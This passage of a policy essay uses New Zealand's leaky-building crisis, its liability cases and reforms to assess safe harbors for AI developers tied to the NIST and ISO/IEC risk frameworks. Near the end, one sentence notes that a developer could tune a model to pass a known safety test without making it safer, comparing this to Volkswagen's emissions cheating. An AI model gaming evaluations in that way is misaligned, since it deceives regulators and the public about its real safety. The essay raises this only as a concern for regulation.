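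Keeping the old prescriptive rule might not have achieved the same result. The rule required treatment against insects, and borate happened to protect against rot as well. The standard required a boric acid concentration of only 0.1% in the core of the timber, but when the research institute Forest Research analyzed samples from 2002 and 2003, the average across the whole piece was more than 0.6%, which was enough to resist decay. Another permitted treatment used a solvent carrying only an insecticide, which did not protect against rot. Drysdale thinks that, given the demand for dry timber, producers would just as likely have switched to that. They could therefore have complied with the old rule while removing the protection against rot, which mattered most.

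The document was also slow to change. Warning signs of decay had appeared by 1999, a year after the Authority accepted untreated framing. In 2003 the Authority proposed requiring treatment for all framing, but major timber producers objected. According to Scoop's *Treated Timber Changes*, the version the Authority adopted that December required more treatment in some situations but still allowed extensive use of untreated timber. External walls now generally needed treated framing unless the house was single-storey, with eaves and a brick veneer over a drained cavity. According to Standards New Zealand, the requirements applied to consents issued from April 1, 2004, and builders with earlier consents could still use untreated timber if they finished within a year.

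The Authority kept accepting untreated timber for about five years after the first warnings. If untreated timber had been an alternative solution, an alert council could in theory have refused it sooner. But treated framing had become hard to buy, and few councils had shown much willingness to refuse anything.

### Whether any leaky building met the code

The Building Today columnist defends the code by arguing that "not one leaky building complied" with it. Mumford agrees that buildings damaged by leaks did not meet the code's performance requirements, and concludes that councils were wrong to approve designs with monolithic cladding.

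As a statement about results, this is true almost by definition, because the code required roofs and walls to keep out water that could damage the building. But a leak does not show what the builder did. A house that followed an approved document in every detail and still leaked would also have failed the code's performance test, even though the law deemed it compliant. The columnist's factual claim that the documents never included face-sealed cladding is more useful.

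Mumford, a government official, had earlier written a thesis on the failure, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, which drew on the reviews as well as the Authority's determinations, adjudications and court cases. The dispute records are a useful check on Hunn and colleagues, who relied heavily on confidential interviews with an industry whose members often blamed each other. But the records are a skewed sample because they cover only disputed buildings.

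The thesis concludes that the 1991 reform removed the institutions that had pooled knowledge about building methods, and that nothing replaced them. Under the old system, committees of technical experts and community representatives changed the standards gradually and learned from failures. The new system allowed larger changes in technology and left councils, certifiers, designers and builders to judge them. Mumford's 2011 article argues that these groups lacked the expertise to do so. No one seems to have formally assessed the risks of monolithic cladding, and there was no robust system for reporting how the new walls performed in use.

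Mumford counts the availability of safe harbors as one sign of good regulation, because firms need to know what the law expects, and does not see them as the flaw. Mumford suggests that a reviewer in the mid-1990s could have been comfortable with the certainty that acceptable solutions gave, but should have worried about the weak evidence, missing feedback and inexperienced decision-makers.

The use of untreated timber complicates this account. The 1995 change came through a New Zealand standard, the kind of institution that Mumford credits with careful, incremental learning. The people involved pooled their knowledge but considered only insects, so they overlooked rot.

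The thesis proposes making better use of real experts and openly treating new technologies as experiments, but warns that both may be hard to do. If regulators can't manage the risks of a large technological jump, they may have to go back to slow trial and error in high-risk areas. This is an argument for limiting AI safe harbors to systems whose failures people already understand.

### Similar walls in British Columbia and North Carolina

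Canada and the United States also had leaky homes, which is evidence against blaming New Zealand's leaks on its performance-based rules. Mumford notes that New Zealand had adopted an unusually pure performance-based approach, while other countries' building rules generally remained quite prescriptive.

In Vancouver, developers built about 800 condominium complexes of three or four storeys between 1980 and 1995. More than half of them leaked, according to figures from Hunn and colleagues. The damage affected an estimated 50,000 units. Each was worth about C$150,000 and cost C$35,000 to C$40,000 to repair. The builders' home warranty scheme collapsed. The city first revised its code guidelines, and when that failed, it stopped most construction with polystyrene-and-plaster cladding in January 1996. Canada's National Research Council found that water was getting in at windows, at the joints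 between walls and roofs, and wherever something passed through the wall.

North Carolina's 1997 drainage rule covered the same type of cladding. The state's building code council had adopted the rule in March 1996, along with a requirement that manufacturers give a 20-year warranty. Georgia passed a similar law in 1997.

The American causes included larger and more complex houses, the loss of eaves, missing flashings, misuse of sealants and trades working in the wrong order. People in New Zealand independently named the same causes to Hunn and colleagues. In 1998 the head of a company that owned one of the American cladding makers said that until two years earlier the firm had thought of its product as just one component and had expected the builder to make the parts work together.

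Peter May, in a 2003 article that Layton quotes, concluded from this kind of evidence that New Zealand would have had leaky buildings under its old rules too, but he thought the problems "very likely would have been identified and addressed before becoming a crisis". This is plausible because under prescriptive rules someone has to approve a new method for general use before it spreads, and can later withdraw that approval for everyone at once. In New Zealand each council decided separately and often did not hear about failures elsewhere.

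Vancouver's experience only partly supports May's argument. Its leaky complexes dated back to 1980, but the city did not ban the cladding until 1996, when the number of damaged homes was similar to PwC's later consensus estimate for all of New Zealand. Once the city started to act, it moved faster than New Zealand, going from revised guidelines to a near ban in three years. New Zealand took about five years to get from the first signs of decay to new timber rules, and its revised requirements for external moisture did not apply to new consents until February 2005.

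The Authority could also have learned from Vancouver and North Carolina, which had both acted before it approved untreated framing in 1998. A regulator that followed overseas experience closely would have known that walls without drainage trapped water, and could have asked how that water would affect untreated timber.

Hunn and colleagues agreed that the less prescriptive approach had allowed the rapid growth in leak-prone housing. But they found "not sufficient evidence" that the performance-based philosophy was to blame, and reported almost universal support for it in the industry. Their view deserves some caution because the Authority had commissioned the inquiry and, in August 2002, they had not yet finished assessing whether the Act and its administration were at fault.

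### Whether the reform cost more than it gained

PwC estimated the cost of repairs, but the cost of the 1991 reform depends on what would have happened without it. Layton roughly calculates the reform's cost in five steps.

| Step | Cost, NZ$ billion |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate, in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices | 5.6 |
| Discount to 1991 at 8% a year | 1.9 |
| Remove failures that would have happened anyway | 1.46 |
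| Remove goods and services tax | 1.30 |
| Add 10% for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

The first step reflects that residential building prices roughly doubled between 1991 and 2008. The second step, discounting, reduces the remaining figure the most. It gives less weight to costs further in the future, and because Layton spreads the repairs evenly from 1993 to 2020, $100 of repairs counts for about $34 on average.

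The third step uses May's view that the old rules would have caught the problem sooner. Layton assumes this would have taken three years, and so removes the first three of the 13 years of building under the 1991 regime. Layton also excludes tax, because the government's gain offsets the payer's loss, and the health effects of mould and stress, which are hard to price.

This cost has to be weighed against the benefit of letting builders innovate. All building work in New Zealand from 1993 to 2005 was worth $77.44 billion in 1991 prices. The $1.43 billion cost is about 1.8% of that, so Layton suggests that the reform could have paid for itself if it raised building productivity by slightly more than 1.8% on average. Zuccollo and Hensen restate this as 1.8% per year, but Layton's figure is an average gain over the whole period, which requires much less than 1.8% of extra growth every year.

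Layton's comparison is flawed because it discounts the repair costs but not the building output. If the output is spread evenly over the 13 years and discounted at the same 8% from the same starting point, it falls from $77.44 billion to about $40 billion. The break-even gain then rises to about 3.5%, nearly twice Layton's figure. It would be slightly higher if more of the building happened in the later years.

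Other assumptions matter as much. With the output discounted in this way, the break-even gain would be about 4.6% if the old rules would have prevented every leak, about 2.5% if they would have taken six years to catch the problem instead of three, and about 7% if the expert panel was right about the $23 billion. Layton also counts no benefit from better methods that builders kept using after 2005, and including that benefit would lower the break-even gain.

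A gain of 3.5% is still not implausible, since it would have required productivity to grow about 0.6 percentage points a year faster from 1993 to 2005 than it otherwise would have. But Layton calculates the gain needed and doesn't measure the actual gain. Zuccollo and Hensen are therefore right to call the evidence of a net cost inconclusive, and the evidence of a net benefit is equally inconclusive. Layton also points out that New Zealand would have been much better off with the innovation and without the leaks.

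Even a reform that paid for itself overall could have ruined some people. Any productivity gain would have been spread thinly across everyone who paid for a building, while the repair bills fell on the owners of perhaps 42,000 homes and on anyone they successfully sued.

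## Who paid for the leaky homes, and what the lawsuits changed

An owner with a rotting house could sue anyone whose carelessness had helped cause the damage, including the developer, the builder, the designer, the council and the cladding manufacturer. In practice, owners had fewer choices, because many building companies no longer existed. Councils, which Layton calls the "last person standing", still existed and could raise money through rates, New Zealand's local property taxes.

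The people who designed the 1991 regime had given little thought to who would pay for defects. Until 1987 a government body, the Building Performance Guarantee Corporation, had protected people who bought new houses. The commission that drafted the new regime wanted to restore similar protection, but Parliament left it out. In *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (2010), the economist Easton asks whom an owner was supposed to sue if the cladding fell off after 14 years. The regime relied on the threat of lawsuits to keep builders careful, but so many people worked on each house that fault was hard to prove, and some of them would have left the industry by the time the damage appeared.

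### *Hamlin* and joint and several liability

The councils' liability rests on *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin* (1996), a case about a house with faulty foundations that a council inspector had passed. Britain's House of Lords had recently ruled that English councils did not have to compensate owners for this kind of loss. New Zealand's Court of Appeal refused to follow that ruling, partly because New Zealanders were used to relying on official checks when they bought homes. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, upheld that decision. It noted that Parliament had not changed the rule in the 1991 Act, though it could have. Chief Justice Sian Elias recounts this history in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Body Corporate No. 207624 v North Shore City Council* (2012), a case about a hotel.

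After *Hamlin*, a council knew that it could owe damages for a careless inspection. Joint and several liability made the possible bill much larger. Suppose a leak causes a $300,000 loss, and a court finds the builder 80% at fault and the council 20%. The owner can collect all $300,000 from the council, which can then try to recover $240,000 from the builder. If the building company has gone into liquidation, the council bears the whole loss.

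A council in that position pays for much more than the harm its own carelessness caused. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that people who face such liability, and are unsure how much care the law requires, may take too much. Councils in the 1990s were not overly careful, since they approved thousands of the walls that later leaked.

### Why the regulator did not pay

The Building Industry Authority had approved the documents that councils had to accept, so it was an obvious target for lawsuits by anyone left with a bill. By 2005 Parliament had abolished it and the Crown had taken over its liabilities. The first major test case concerned Sacramento, a 153-unit complex that needed about $20 million in repairs. lawreports.nz's *Attorney-General v Body Corporate 200200* (2007) lists the duties that the Authority allegedly owed the owners. One was a duty of care in preparing the acceptable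 solution on durability, the document that accepted untreated framing from 1998. The others concerned its reviews of a private certifier's work and insurance arrangements.

The Crown's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the Authority, which had only 13 staff, was "not a consumer protection agency", according to the NZ Herald. Robert Fardell, who represented the owners, replied that Parliament had created the Authority to provide safeguards. On December 1, 2005, five judges unanimously struck out the claims, ending them before trial because they would have failed in law even if the alleged facts were true. Mondaq's *NZ Local Government Bulletin* (2005) said the ruling left little prospect of recovering money from the Crown in almost 4,000 other leaky-building claims. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal.

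North Shore City Council tried again in *North Shore City Council v The Attorney-General* (2012), a Supreme Court of New Zealand case about an apartment block named The Grange. The council had approved cladding fixed directly over untreated timber in April 1999 and certified the finished building a year later. When the owners sued, the council asked the Crown to share the cost, and it later settled with the owners. The council argued that the Authority had reviewed the council's procedures in 1995, given them a "clean bill of health", and failed to correct this after the survey company Prendos began warning the Authority in April 1998 about walls of this type.

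Four of the five judges rejected the claim. They reasoned that the Authority had no power to direct a council's daily work, while the council employed specialists, could raise its fees to pay for better inspections, and had a legal duty to do whatever research it needed. The council was asking the Authority to protect it from its own negligence. The 1995 review was also a weak endorsement. The reviewers had looked at six buildings, only one of them with monolithic cladding, and had warned that half-hour inspection slots might be too short.

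Elias disagreed and would have sent the case to trial. In her view the Act created an interlocking system in which the Authority, the councils and the certifiers each had a separate job and should answer for doing it badly. She pointed out that a council or an owner who doubted a design could ask the Authority for an official ruling, which would have protected a council that relied on it. If the Authority knew these walls were failing and kept quiet, it took away their reason to ask for a ruling.

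The majority accepted that the Authority could be liable for a careless ruling on a particular dispute or for carelessly accrediting a product. But it was not liable to owners if the timber document was wrong, even though every council in the country had to accept that document and the Authority had the power to withdraw it. Liability might not have made the Authority more careful, because the Crown would probably have paid the damages, and a small agency might have responded by approving fewer documents.

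### How far the councils' duty reached

Councils also tried to narrow *Hamlin*. Sunset Terraces was a row of 21 two-storey townhouses in Auckland, built in 1997 and 1998 with untreated frames and monolithic cladding, according to Building Today's *Sunset Terraces*. The owners sued the developers, the designer and the council. The council argued that any duty it owed was only to people living in their own low-cost, stand-alone houses.

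In *North Shore City Council v Body Corporate 188529 (Sunset Terraces)* (2010), the Supreme Court of New Zealand rejected that limit. It upheld *Hamlin* because people had arranged their affairs around it and because the judges thought it was right. They held that a council owes the duty to the first owner and later buyers of any building whose plans show that it is meant to be a home, including a block of apartments. A builder could therefore sell up and close, leaving the council open to claims from later owners.

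The councils' duty did not cover buildings that a private certifier had checked. *McNamara and Ors v Auckland City Council* (2012), a Supreme Court of New Zealand case, concerned a house in Remuera, Auckland. The developer had hired a company, Approved Building Certifiers, and the council had to accept the company's certificate that the plans met the code. In December 2002, as concern about leaks grew, the Authority restricted the company so that, for external moisture, it could certify only buildings that followed the official acceptable solution.

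The Remuera house did not follow it, but the company issued the final certificate in 2004 anyway. The McNamara family's trustees bought the house after their solicitors obtained that certificate, and the house leaked. The council had taken over perhaps several hundred of the company's other projects but not this one, and it did not ask whether the company still had the authority to certify the house.

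The judges ruled four to one for the council. Three thought a duty to check the certificate would be inconsistent with the Act, which required councils to accept such certificates, and the fourth relied on the good-faith immunity in section 50(3). Elias again dissented, arguing that this left an "unaccountable gap" in the system. The restriction was sensible in itself. The Authority no longer trusted the company to judge alternative solutions but still let it check buildings against a detailed document. But no one made sure the company kept to the restriction, and the law gave the council no financial reason to do so.

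A lower-court judge later limited the effect of *McNamara*. NBR's *Leaky building law* reported that the owners of the Landings apartments in Auckland could pursue a $10 million claim against the council. The judge distinguished their case, which involved a building certificate, from *McNamara*, which involved a code compliance certificate.

Five months after *McNamara*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand extended the councils' duty to commercial buildings. The case concerned Spencer on Byron, a 23-storey Auckland tower with 249 hotel rooms and six penthouses, where the owners of 219 units sued the council. The Court of Appeal had dismissed the claim because it thought councils owed a duty only to the owners of wholly residential buildings. The council argued that commercial buyers were more likely to rely on their own experts, but the Supreme Court held that the 1991 Act did not distinguish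 between homes and other buildings. It allowed the claim to go ahead without deciding whether the council had been careless.

### Claims against the cladding makers

Owners had another reason to look beyond the councils, because some cladding manufacturers were large companies still in business. *Carter Holt Harvey Limited v Minister of Education*, which the Supreme Court of New Zealand decided in 2016, involved Shadowclad, a cladding sheet on many New Zealand schools. The Ministry of Education alleged that the sheets lacked enough preservative, absorbed water and passed it into the frames. Three other companies settled. Carter Holt Harvey asked the courts to strike out most of the claims, arguing that the contracts between itself, the merchants and the builders already allocated the risk.

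The judges unanimously let the claims go to trial. They doubted that a manufacturer's terms of supply would count for as much as a contract the parties had negotiated, with lawyers' help, for a particular project. Like the *Spencer on Byron* judgment, this was a ruling on whether the owners had an arguable case. It did not establish that Shadowclad was defective.

The owners of houses clad in Harditex did get a full trial. James Hardie sold this sheet cladding system from 1987 to 2005, according to the Courts of New Zealand's *Cridge v Studorp Limited* (2024). The owners argued that the sheets were absorbent and that the system let in water, but they lost in the High Court in August 2021 and in the Court of Appeal on September 26, 2024. The Court of Appeal held that James Hardie owed the owners a duty of care, the first time an appeal court had ruled this way about a cladding maker after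 a full trial, according to MinterEllison's *Court of Appeal upholds High Court decision in Cridge v Studorp Limited* (2024). But it agreed with the High Court that the company had not breached that duty. Two similar class actions had settled, in August 2021 and April 2023, as Russell McVeagh's *Cridge v Studorp Ltd [2024] NZCA 483* (2024) reports. In March 2025 the remaining owners abandoned their attempt to appeal to the Supreme Court.

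Manufacturers now have to expect lawsuits from people who never bought from them directly. An owner still has to prove the company was careless, which the Harditex owners could not do after years of litigation. An AI developer is in a similar position to a cladding maker because it supplies a component that other firms build into a product, and the injured person often has no contract with the developer.

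### The ten-year limit

Many owners lost the right to sue before they knew they had a claim. The ordinary deadline in New Zealand was six years from when the damage occurred. For building work, the law also bars claims over anything a builder, designer or council did more than ten years earlier, even if the damage was hidden. If a council carelessly certified a house in 1996, the owner had until 2006 to start a claim, but most owners had not heard of leaky homes before 2002.

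The cutoff also protects people who admit fault. In the dispute behind *Auckland Council v The Chief Executive*, a High Court of New Zealand case, the council conceded that it had negligently inspected a homeowner's property but argued that it owed nothing because the ten years had passed.

The code required cladding to last 15 years and framing 50, both longer than the ten-year cutoff for lawsuits, so a wall could fail well within its required life when it was too late to sue anyone who had built or inspected it. Easton asked about cladding that falls off after 14 years. The owner could at most sue the manufacturer, because the judges in the Carter Holt Harvey case held that the cutoff does not apply to claims over defective building products. As the houses aged, owners had even more reason to sue manufacturers.

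The government set up a cheaper route for claims in 2002 and improved it with a specialist tribunal in 2007. *Weathertight homes*, an account by MBIE, the responsible ministry, reports that about 90% of the tribunal's claims settled, most of them in mediation. The terms of mediation are confidential, so the public cannot see how much of each bill builders, councils and owners paid.

*Are leaky buildings behind us?* (Crosbie, 2021) reports that by January 2021 owners had lodged 7,385 claims covering 12,822 properties, about 30% of the 42,000 homes in PwC's estimate. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because some owners went straight to court. But the figure suggests that most owners of damaged homes never claimed, whether because they were out of time, never found the damage or preferred to repair or sell the house quietly. In Shavell's model, even defendants that can pay in full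 have less incentive to take care when victims are unlikely to sue.

### The 2011 repair scheme

In March 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that councils owed a duty to owners whether or not they lived in the building. The councils faced very large bills, and the government agreed to help. Under a 2011 scheme, the government and a participating council would each pay 25% of approved repair costs. The owner would pay the other half, and the government could guarantee a loan for it. In return, the owner gave up the right to sue the government or that council over the leaks, but could still sue the builder, the designer and others.

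The owner therefore gave up a claim against the party most likely to pay and kept the claims against parties that might no longer exist. On a $300,000 repair, the scheme offered a guaranteed $150,000. An owner with a strong case could hope to get the full $300,000, less legal costs, by suing the council, but might wait years for it. The offer was worth more to owners who had weak evidence or needed to repair the house at once.

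Layton objects that the scheme moved part of the councils' liability onto taxpayers, even though the courts had not held the state responsible. It was one of several government rescues at the time, including payments to depositors in failed finance companies and to homeowners after the Christchurch earthquakes. Layton argues that if people come to expect a rescue whenever losses are large and widespread, they will take risks they would otherwise avoid, a problem economists call moral hazard.

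The objection is stronger for councils than for builders. The scheme did not protect builders, and the leaky houses had already been built by 2011, so the money could not have made anyone careless about them. Any harm would come from councils, developers and buyers learning to expect help next time. Layton accepts that the decision was understandable in a small country where many voters knew someone affected, but suggests that private insurance would be a better protection because insurers would charge careless builders more. Unless most builders bought enough cover, though, politicians would face the same pressure after the next disaster.

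New Zealand still had no national home warranty scheme when Crosbie wrote. The Master Build guarantee for private builders covered rot only if the house scored 12 or less on a chart of weathertightness risk, so it excluded the houses most likely to leak. Crosbie, a director of Prendos, recommends a Canadian system in which licensed builders must provide warranty insurance, including five years of cover for the outer walls and roof. That insurance would protect owners only if the insurer stayed solvent, and British Columbia's earlier warranty scheme had collapsed under claims from leaky condominiums.

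### Building quality after the claims

The lawsuits seem to have made councils more cautious. Crosbie writes that councils have improved but are now "pushing liability back to the industry". Cladding suppliers now help approved installers on site and document the work, which protects the supplier as well as the owner. A 2009 government review found that the building control system cost more than necessary.

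The same review found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the councils were. Strong liability for councils may have encouraged this attitude, since a builder who expects the council to catch mistakes, and pay for any it misses, has less reason to look for them. The government responded with legislation stating that designers and builders are accountable for their own work. Residential building work now also carries ten-year warranties that a contract cannot exclude.

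Defects remained common. A 2014 study by the Building Research Association of New Zealand found compliance defects in 92% of the new houses it surveyed, according to *NZ's $2.5 billion shoddy building bill* (The Conversation, 2026). *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* (Kirby, 2026) reports that 14% to 37% of inspections in Auckland fail the first time, depending on the stage of construction.

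These figures do not show that liability failed. A compliance defect can be minor, and a failed inspection means the council caught the problem. Without a comparable survey from the 1990s, nobody can tell whether defects became more or less common. The 2004 Act also changed many things at once. Councils needed accreditation to issue consents, exterior walls generally needed treated framing, and the rules on cladding became much more detailed. If newer houses leak less, those changes are probably much of the reason.

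Kirby, a construction consultant at Auckland University of Technology, blames a culture that puts speed and cost ahead of quality. To test an alternative, Kirby had Auckland builders complete a set of quality checks before the council inspected their framing. Across 193 inspections, the first-time failure rate fell from about 32% to 27%, a difference of about ten inspections that could be due to chance.

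### The proposal for proportionate liability

In 2025 the government announced that it would make those responsible for defective buildings pay for them by replacing joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each party at fault would pay only its own share. The change was still a proposal on July 30, 2026, according to Kirby.

The table uses the same $300,000 loss, with the builder 80% at fault and the council 20%. It assumes that the building company no longer exists and excludes legal costs.

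| Rule | Council pays | State pays | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 repair scheme | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $60,000 | 0 | $240,000 |

If the builder can still pay, the builder pays $240,000 and the council $60,000 under either liability rule. The choice of rule matters only when someone at fault cannot pay.

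Supporters of the change can argue that local taxpayers should not have to pay for a private company's mistakes. A council that pays only for its own carelessness has less reason to delay a sound design or demand needless paperwork. Builders also could no longer assume that a council would compensate their customers.

The main objection is that when a builder is insolvent, the change would move the builder's share of the loss from the council to the owner, who is usually the person least able to judge the work. It would also do little to make such builders more careful, because a builder who cannot pay damages has less reason to avoid them (the judgment-proof problem). Requiring builders to carry insurance or a warranty would meet much of this objection if insurers charged careless builders more. Colorado's new AI law could create the same difficulty, because it divides liability for discrimination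 by relative fault, and the firm most at fault may have closed.

The government is also expanding a scheme that lets approved companies certify their own work on simple houses. These companies must meet eligibility rules and accept government audits. Kirby warns that without outside checks, builders may miss defects. Under both reforms together, the buyer of a self-certified house would have no council inspection and probably could not sue the council. The buyer's protection would depend largely on the audits and on whether the company was still in business when a defect appeared.

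### What each party could expect to pay

Background liability differed greatly among the people who could have prevented the leaks. It was weak for many builders and developers because they could close a company before the damage appeared. Like a developer below the 20% threshold in the two-measure example, those firms had little to gain from legal protection. Builders who followed the approved documents probably wanted a quick building consent more than a defense in court.

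Councils had strong background liability for buildings they checked themselves, but almost none when they relied in good faith on a private certifier. Under the theory, such an immunity does the most damage when it protects someone who would otherwise have to pay. The council's inaction in *McNamara* is consistent with this, but one case cannot show how often the immunity had this effect.

Strong liability also had limits as a deterrent. New Zealand's courts had held councils responsible for careless inspections since the 1970s, and *Hamlin* confirmed this in 1996. North Shore still approved The Grange in 1999, even though it had no approved document for that type of wall to protect it. Lawsuits came years after careless approvals, ratepayers rather than officials bore the cost, and councils often did not hear that similar walls were failing elsewhere. Liability seems to have changed councils'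 behavior mainly after they had to pay, when tens of thousands of leaky homes had already been built.

A large AI developer, like a council, can pay damages, so a safe harbor could remove an incentive to be careful. A start-up that would close after its first big judgment is more like New Zealand's builders. Neither the threat of a lawsuit nor protection from one is likely to make much difference to how carefully it works.

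## Whether AI risk frameworks are specific enough to stand in for a legal duty

A safe harbor can only be as good as the document a company must follow to qualify for it. New Zealand's approved building documents specified what to put in a wall, and an inspector could check the wall against them. The frameworks that AI laws name describe how to manage risk but let each company decide how much risk is too much. That flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the frameworks a weak substitute for a duty of care, because two companies can follow the same one and end up with very different levels of safety.

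### What the NIST framework asks for

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law on AI research, and NIST wrote it for organizations of any size in any industry. The part that lists what a company should do, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions:

1. Govern: the company sets policies, assigns responsibility for risk and trains its staff.
2. Map: it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
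3. Measure: it tests the system before release and regularly afterwards, and keeps track of the risks.
4. Manage: it ranks the risks, decides what to do about each one and plans for incidents.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. Under Measure 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented", but the subcategory doesn't specify a measure of fairness or a result bad enough to stop a release. Under Measure 1.1, a company starts by measuring its most significant risks and documents any it will not or cannot measure. Under Manage 1.3, it plans a response to each high-priority risk, and the options include "accepting" the risk.

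NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organizations may choose only some of the subcategories. This is sensible advice for a small company with one chatbot, but it creates a problem for a statute like the Texas one, under which a firm must "substantially" comply with a framework to use one branch of the defense. A judge would have to decide how many of the 72 subcategories are enough, and whether a company that skipped the hardest ones had a good reason.

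### Each company sets its own risk tolerance

Map 1.5 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear to achieve its goals. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because the acceptable level depends so much on the use. Under the framework, companies should follow any limits set by law or their industry. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

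Other subcategories depend on the risk tolerance the company chooses. Measure 2.6, on safety, is the closest the framework comes to requiring a result. Before release, the company should demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". This resembles a performance standard, except that the company sets the limit.

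Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants, and tests show that each product wrongly rejects one in 20 qualified applicants. The first company has documented that it will tolerate one in 100, so it has to fix its product before selling it. The second has documented that it will tolerate one in ten, so it can sell its product without fixing it. Both have followed the framework on this point, the second at lower cost.

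The developer with two precautions faces the same choice. With measure A, the documented risk process, it still has a 7% chance of causing $100 million in harm. If it records 7% as the risk it can accept, it can stop there. If it records 2%, it also needs measure B, the extra testing and delayed release. If it gets immunity either way, it has a financial reason to record 7%.

A court could reject a lax risk tolerance, since NIST asks for a reasonable one. But the judge or jury would then have to decide how much risk a reasonable developer would take, as in an ordinary negligence case, and the developer would lose the certainty that supporters of safe harbors want to give it. If the court accepted whatever tolerance the developer had documented, the developer would have that certainty but would also have written its own legal standard. A legislature can avoid this choice only by setting the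 tolerance itself, at least for the uses where it knows enough to pick a number.

NIST acknowledges in its AI Risk Management Framework that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk, that companies can oversimplify or game the measurements, and that laboratory results may not match what happens in use. It adds that where the level of tolerable risk remains unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". A legislature that treats the framework as proof of reasonable care is relying on it for more than NIST claims it can do.

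### ISO/IEC 42001 and the changes to NIST's framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is somewhat firmer. It sets requirements, so an outside auditor can certify a company against it. An annex lists controls, such as assessing a system's impact on people, and a company must justify leaving any of them out. In 2025, ISO and IEC added a companion standard for the organizations that certify companies.

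A company seeking the certificate still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certificate shows that the company runs the required kind of management system, and an auditor could properly issue it to both firms that sell screening software. For a court, its main advantage over NIST's framework is that compliance is easier to determine.

NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the agency is also revising version 1.0 of the framework. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure, which should point operators to more specific practices. According to a notice that now precedes NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), one reason for the revision is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

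Govern 3 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training models. Both provisions will likely be removed or rewritten, for reasons that have little to do with new evidence about what makes AI safe. A state that ties legal protection to the framework lets NIST, a federal agency that takes instructions from the president, change the conditions for that protection.

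New Zealand's 1991 Act at least protected people who had relied on an approved document before the regulator withdrew it. A state that names NIST's framework without a version or a date leaves the courts to decide whether people who relied on an earlier version are still protected.

### An acceptable solution beside a subcategory

The approved building documents and the NIST framework seem to differ most in whether an outsider could tell that someone had followed them, and whether following them would produce a safe result.

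| Provision | Could an outsider tell? | Would the result be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's moisture document: sealant is acceptable for weatherproofing joints | Mostly, by looking at the joint | Often not, because many sealed joints leaked |
| New Zealand's durability document: untreated framing is acceptable if it is kiln-dried and stays at or below 18% moisture | Yes on delivery, but not over the life of the wall | Only if the cladding keeps water out |
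| NIST Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerance | Yes, by asking for the document | Not necessarily, because the company may tolerate a lot |
| NIST Measure 2.6: demonstrate that the system is safe and within tolerance | Partly, with access to the tests and someone able to judge them | Only if the tolerance is strict and the tests are good |

The building provisions were more specific than AI risk frameworks, which made them easier to check but did not make them right. More precise AI rules would therefore help a court decide whether a developer had complied, but they would protect the public only if the people who wrote them knew which precautions worked.

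The NIST framework recommends hardly any particular technique, so it is unlikely to spread a bad one the way the sealant clause did. But a developer using a bad technique can still comply with the framework.

### When each type of rule works

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that the choice between regulating firms' methods, results or management depends on how much it costs the government to measure the harm firms cause, and on how similar the firms are and how quickly their technology changes. If measurement is cheap, performance-based rules work well, because firms can find the least expensive way to reach the target. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, a prescriptive rule can work, because one good method will suit nearly all of them. If the harm is hard to measure and the firms are very different, both approaches do badly, and the best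 option may be to make each firm plan for its own risks.

AI seems to belong in this last group. Systems that screen applicants, drive cars and write software have little in common, and the harm they cause is often hard to observe. A fixed test can also mislead. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. A developer could similarly tune a model to pass a known safety test without making it safer in ordinary use. Coglianese and Crum therefore have good reason to recommend management-based rules for AI.

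The theory also fits New Zealand's experience reasonably well. A performance-based rule was poorly suited to moisture damage, which is hard to measure in a new house because leaks and rot can take years to appear. Conventional houses were similar enough for prescriptive instructions to work, and the group builders' houses mostly stayed dry. The one-off houses with new types of cladding varied and were hard to test, and nobody was required to run a process for finding out what might go wrong with them.

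Such a process might have helped. Coglianese and Lazer expect planning to be most valuable where harm comes from breakdowns in complex systems, or where many people must coordinate their work. The leaky homes had both problems, since often no one made sure that the parts of a wall worked together. NIST's framework covers much of what was missing. Under Map 4, a company examines the risks of every component, including those it buys from others. Under Manage 4.3, it tells the people affected about incidents and errors. If New Zealand's cladding makers and builders had done this in the mid-1990s, news of the first rotten frames might have reached councils years earlier.

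These are good reasons to have AI companies run a risk process, but weaker reasons to treat the process as proof that a company has met its duty. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government will check whether firms plan properly and, in most cases, whether they carry out their plans. Without those checks, they expect firms to choose plans that keep their own costs down.

### Whether a firm will carry out its own plan

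Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of C, based on E(M), its estimate of what it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. Once it has a plan, it learns the actual payoff, M. What the law has to do depends on whether E(M) is larger than C and whether M is positive.

| Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law has to require | Example |
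|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary environmental audits in Europe |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | Environmental plans that cost more than the firm expected |
| No | No | Planning and carrying it out | Food safety plans |

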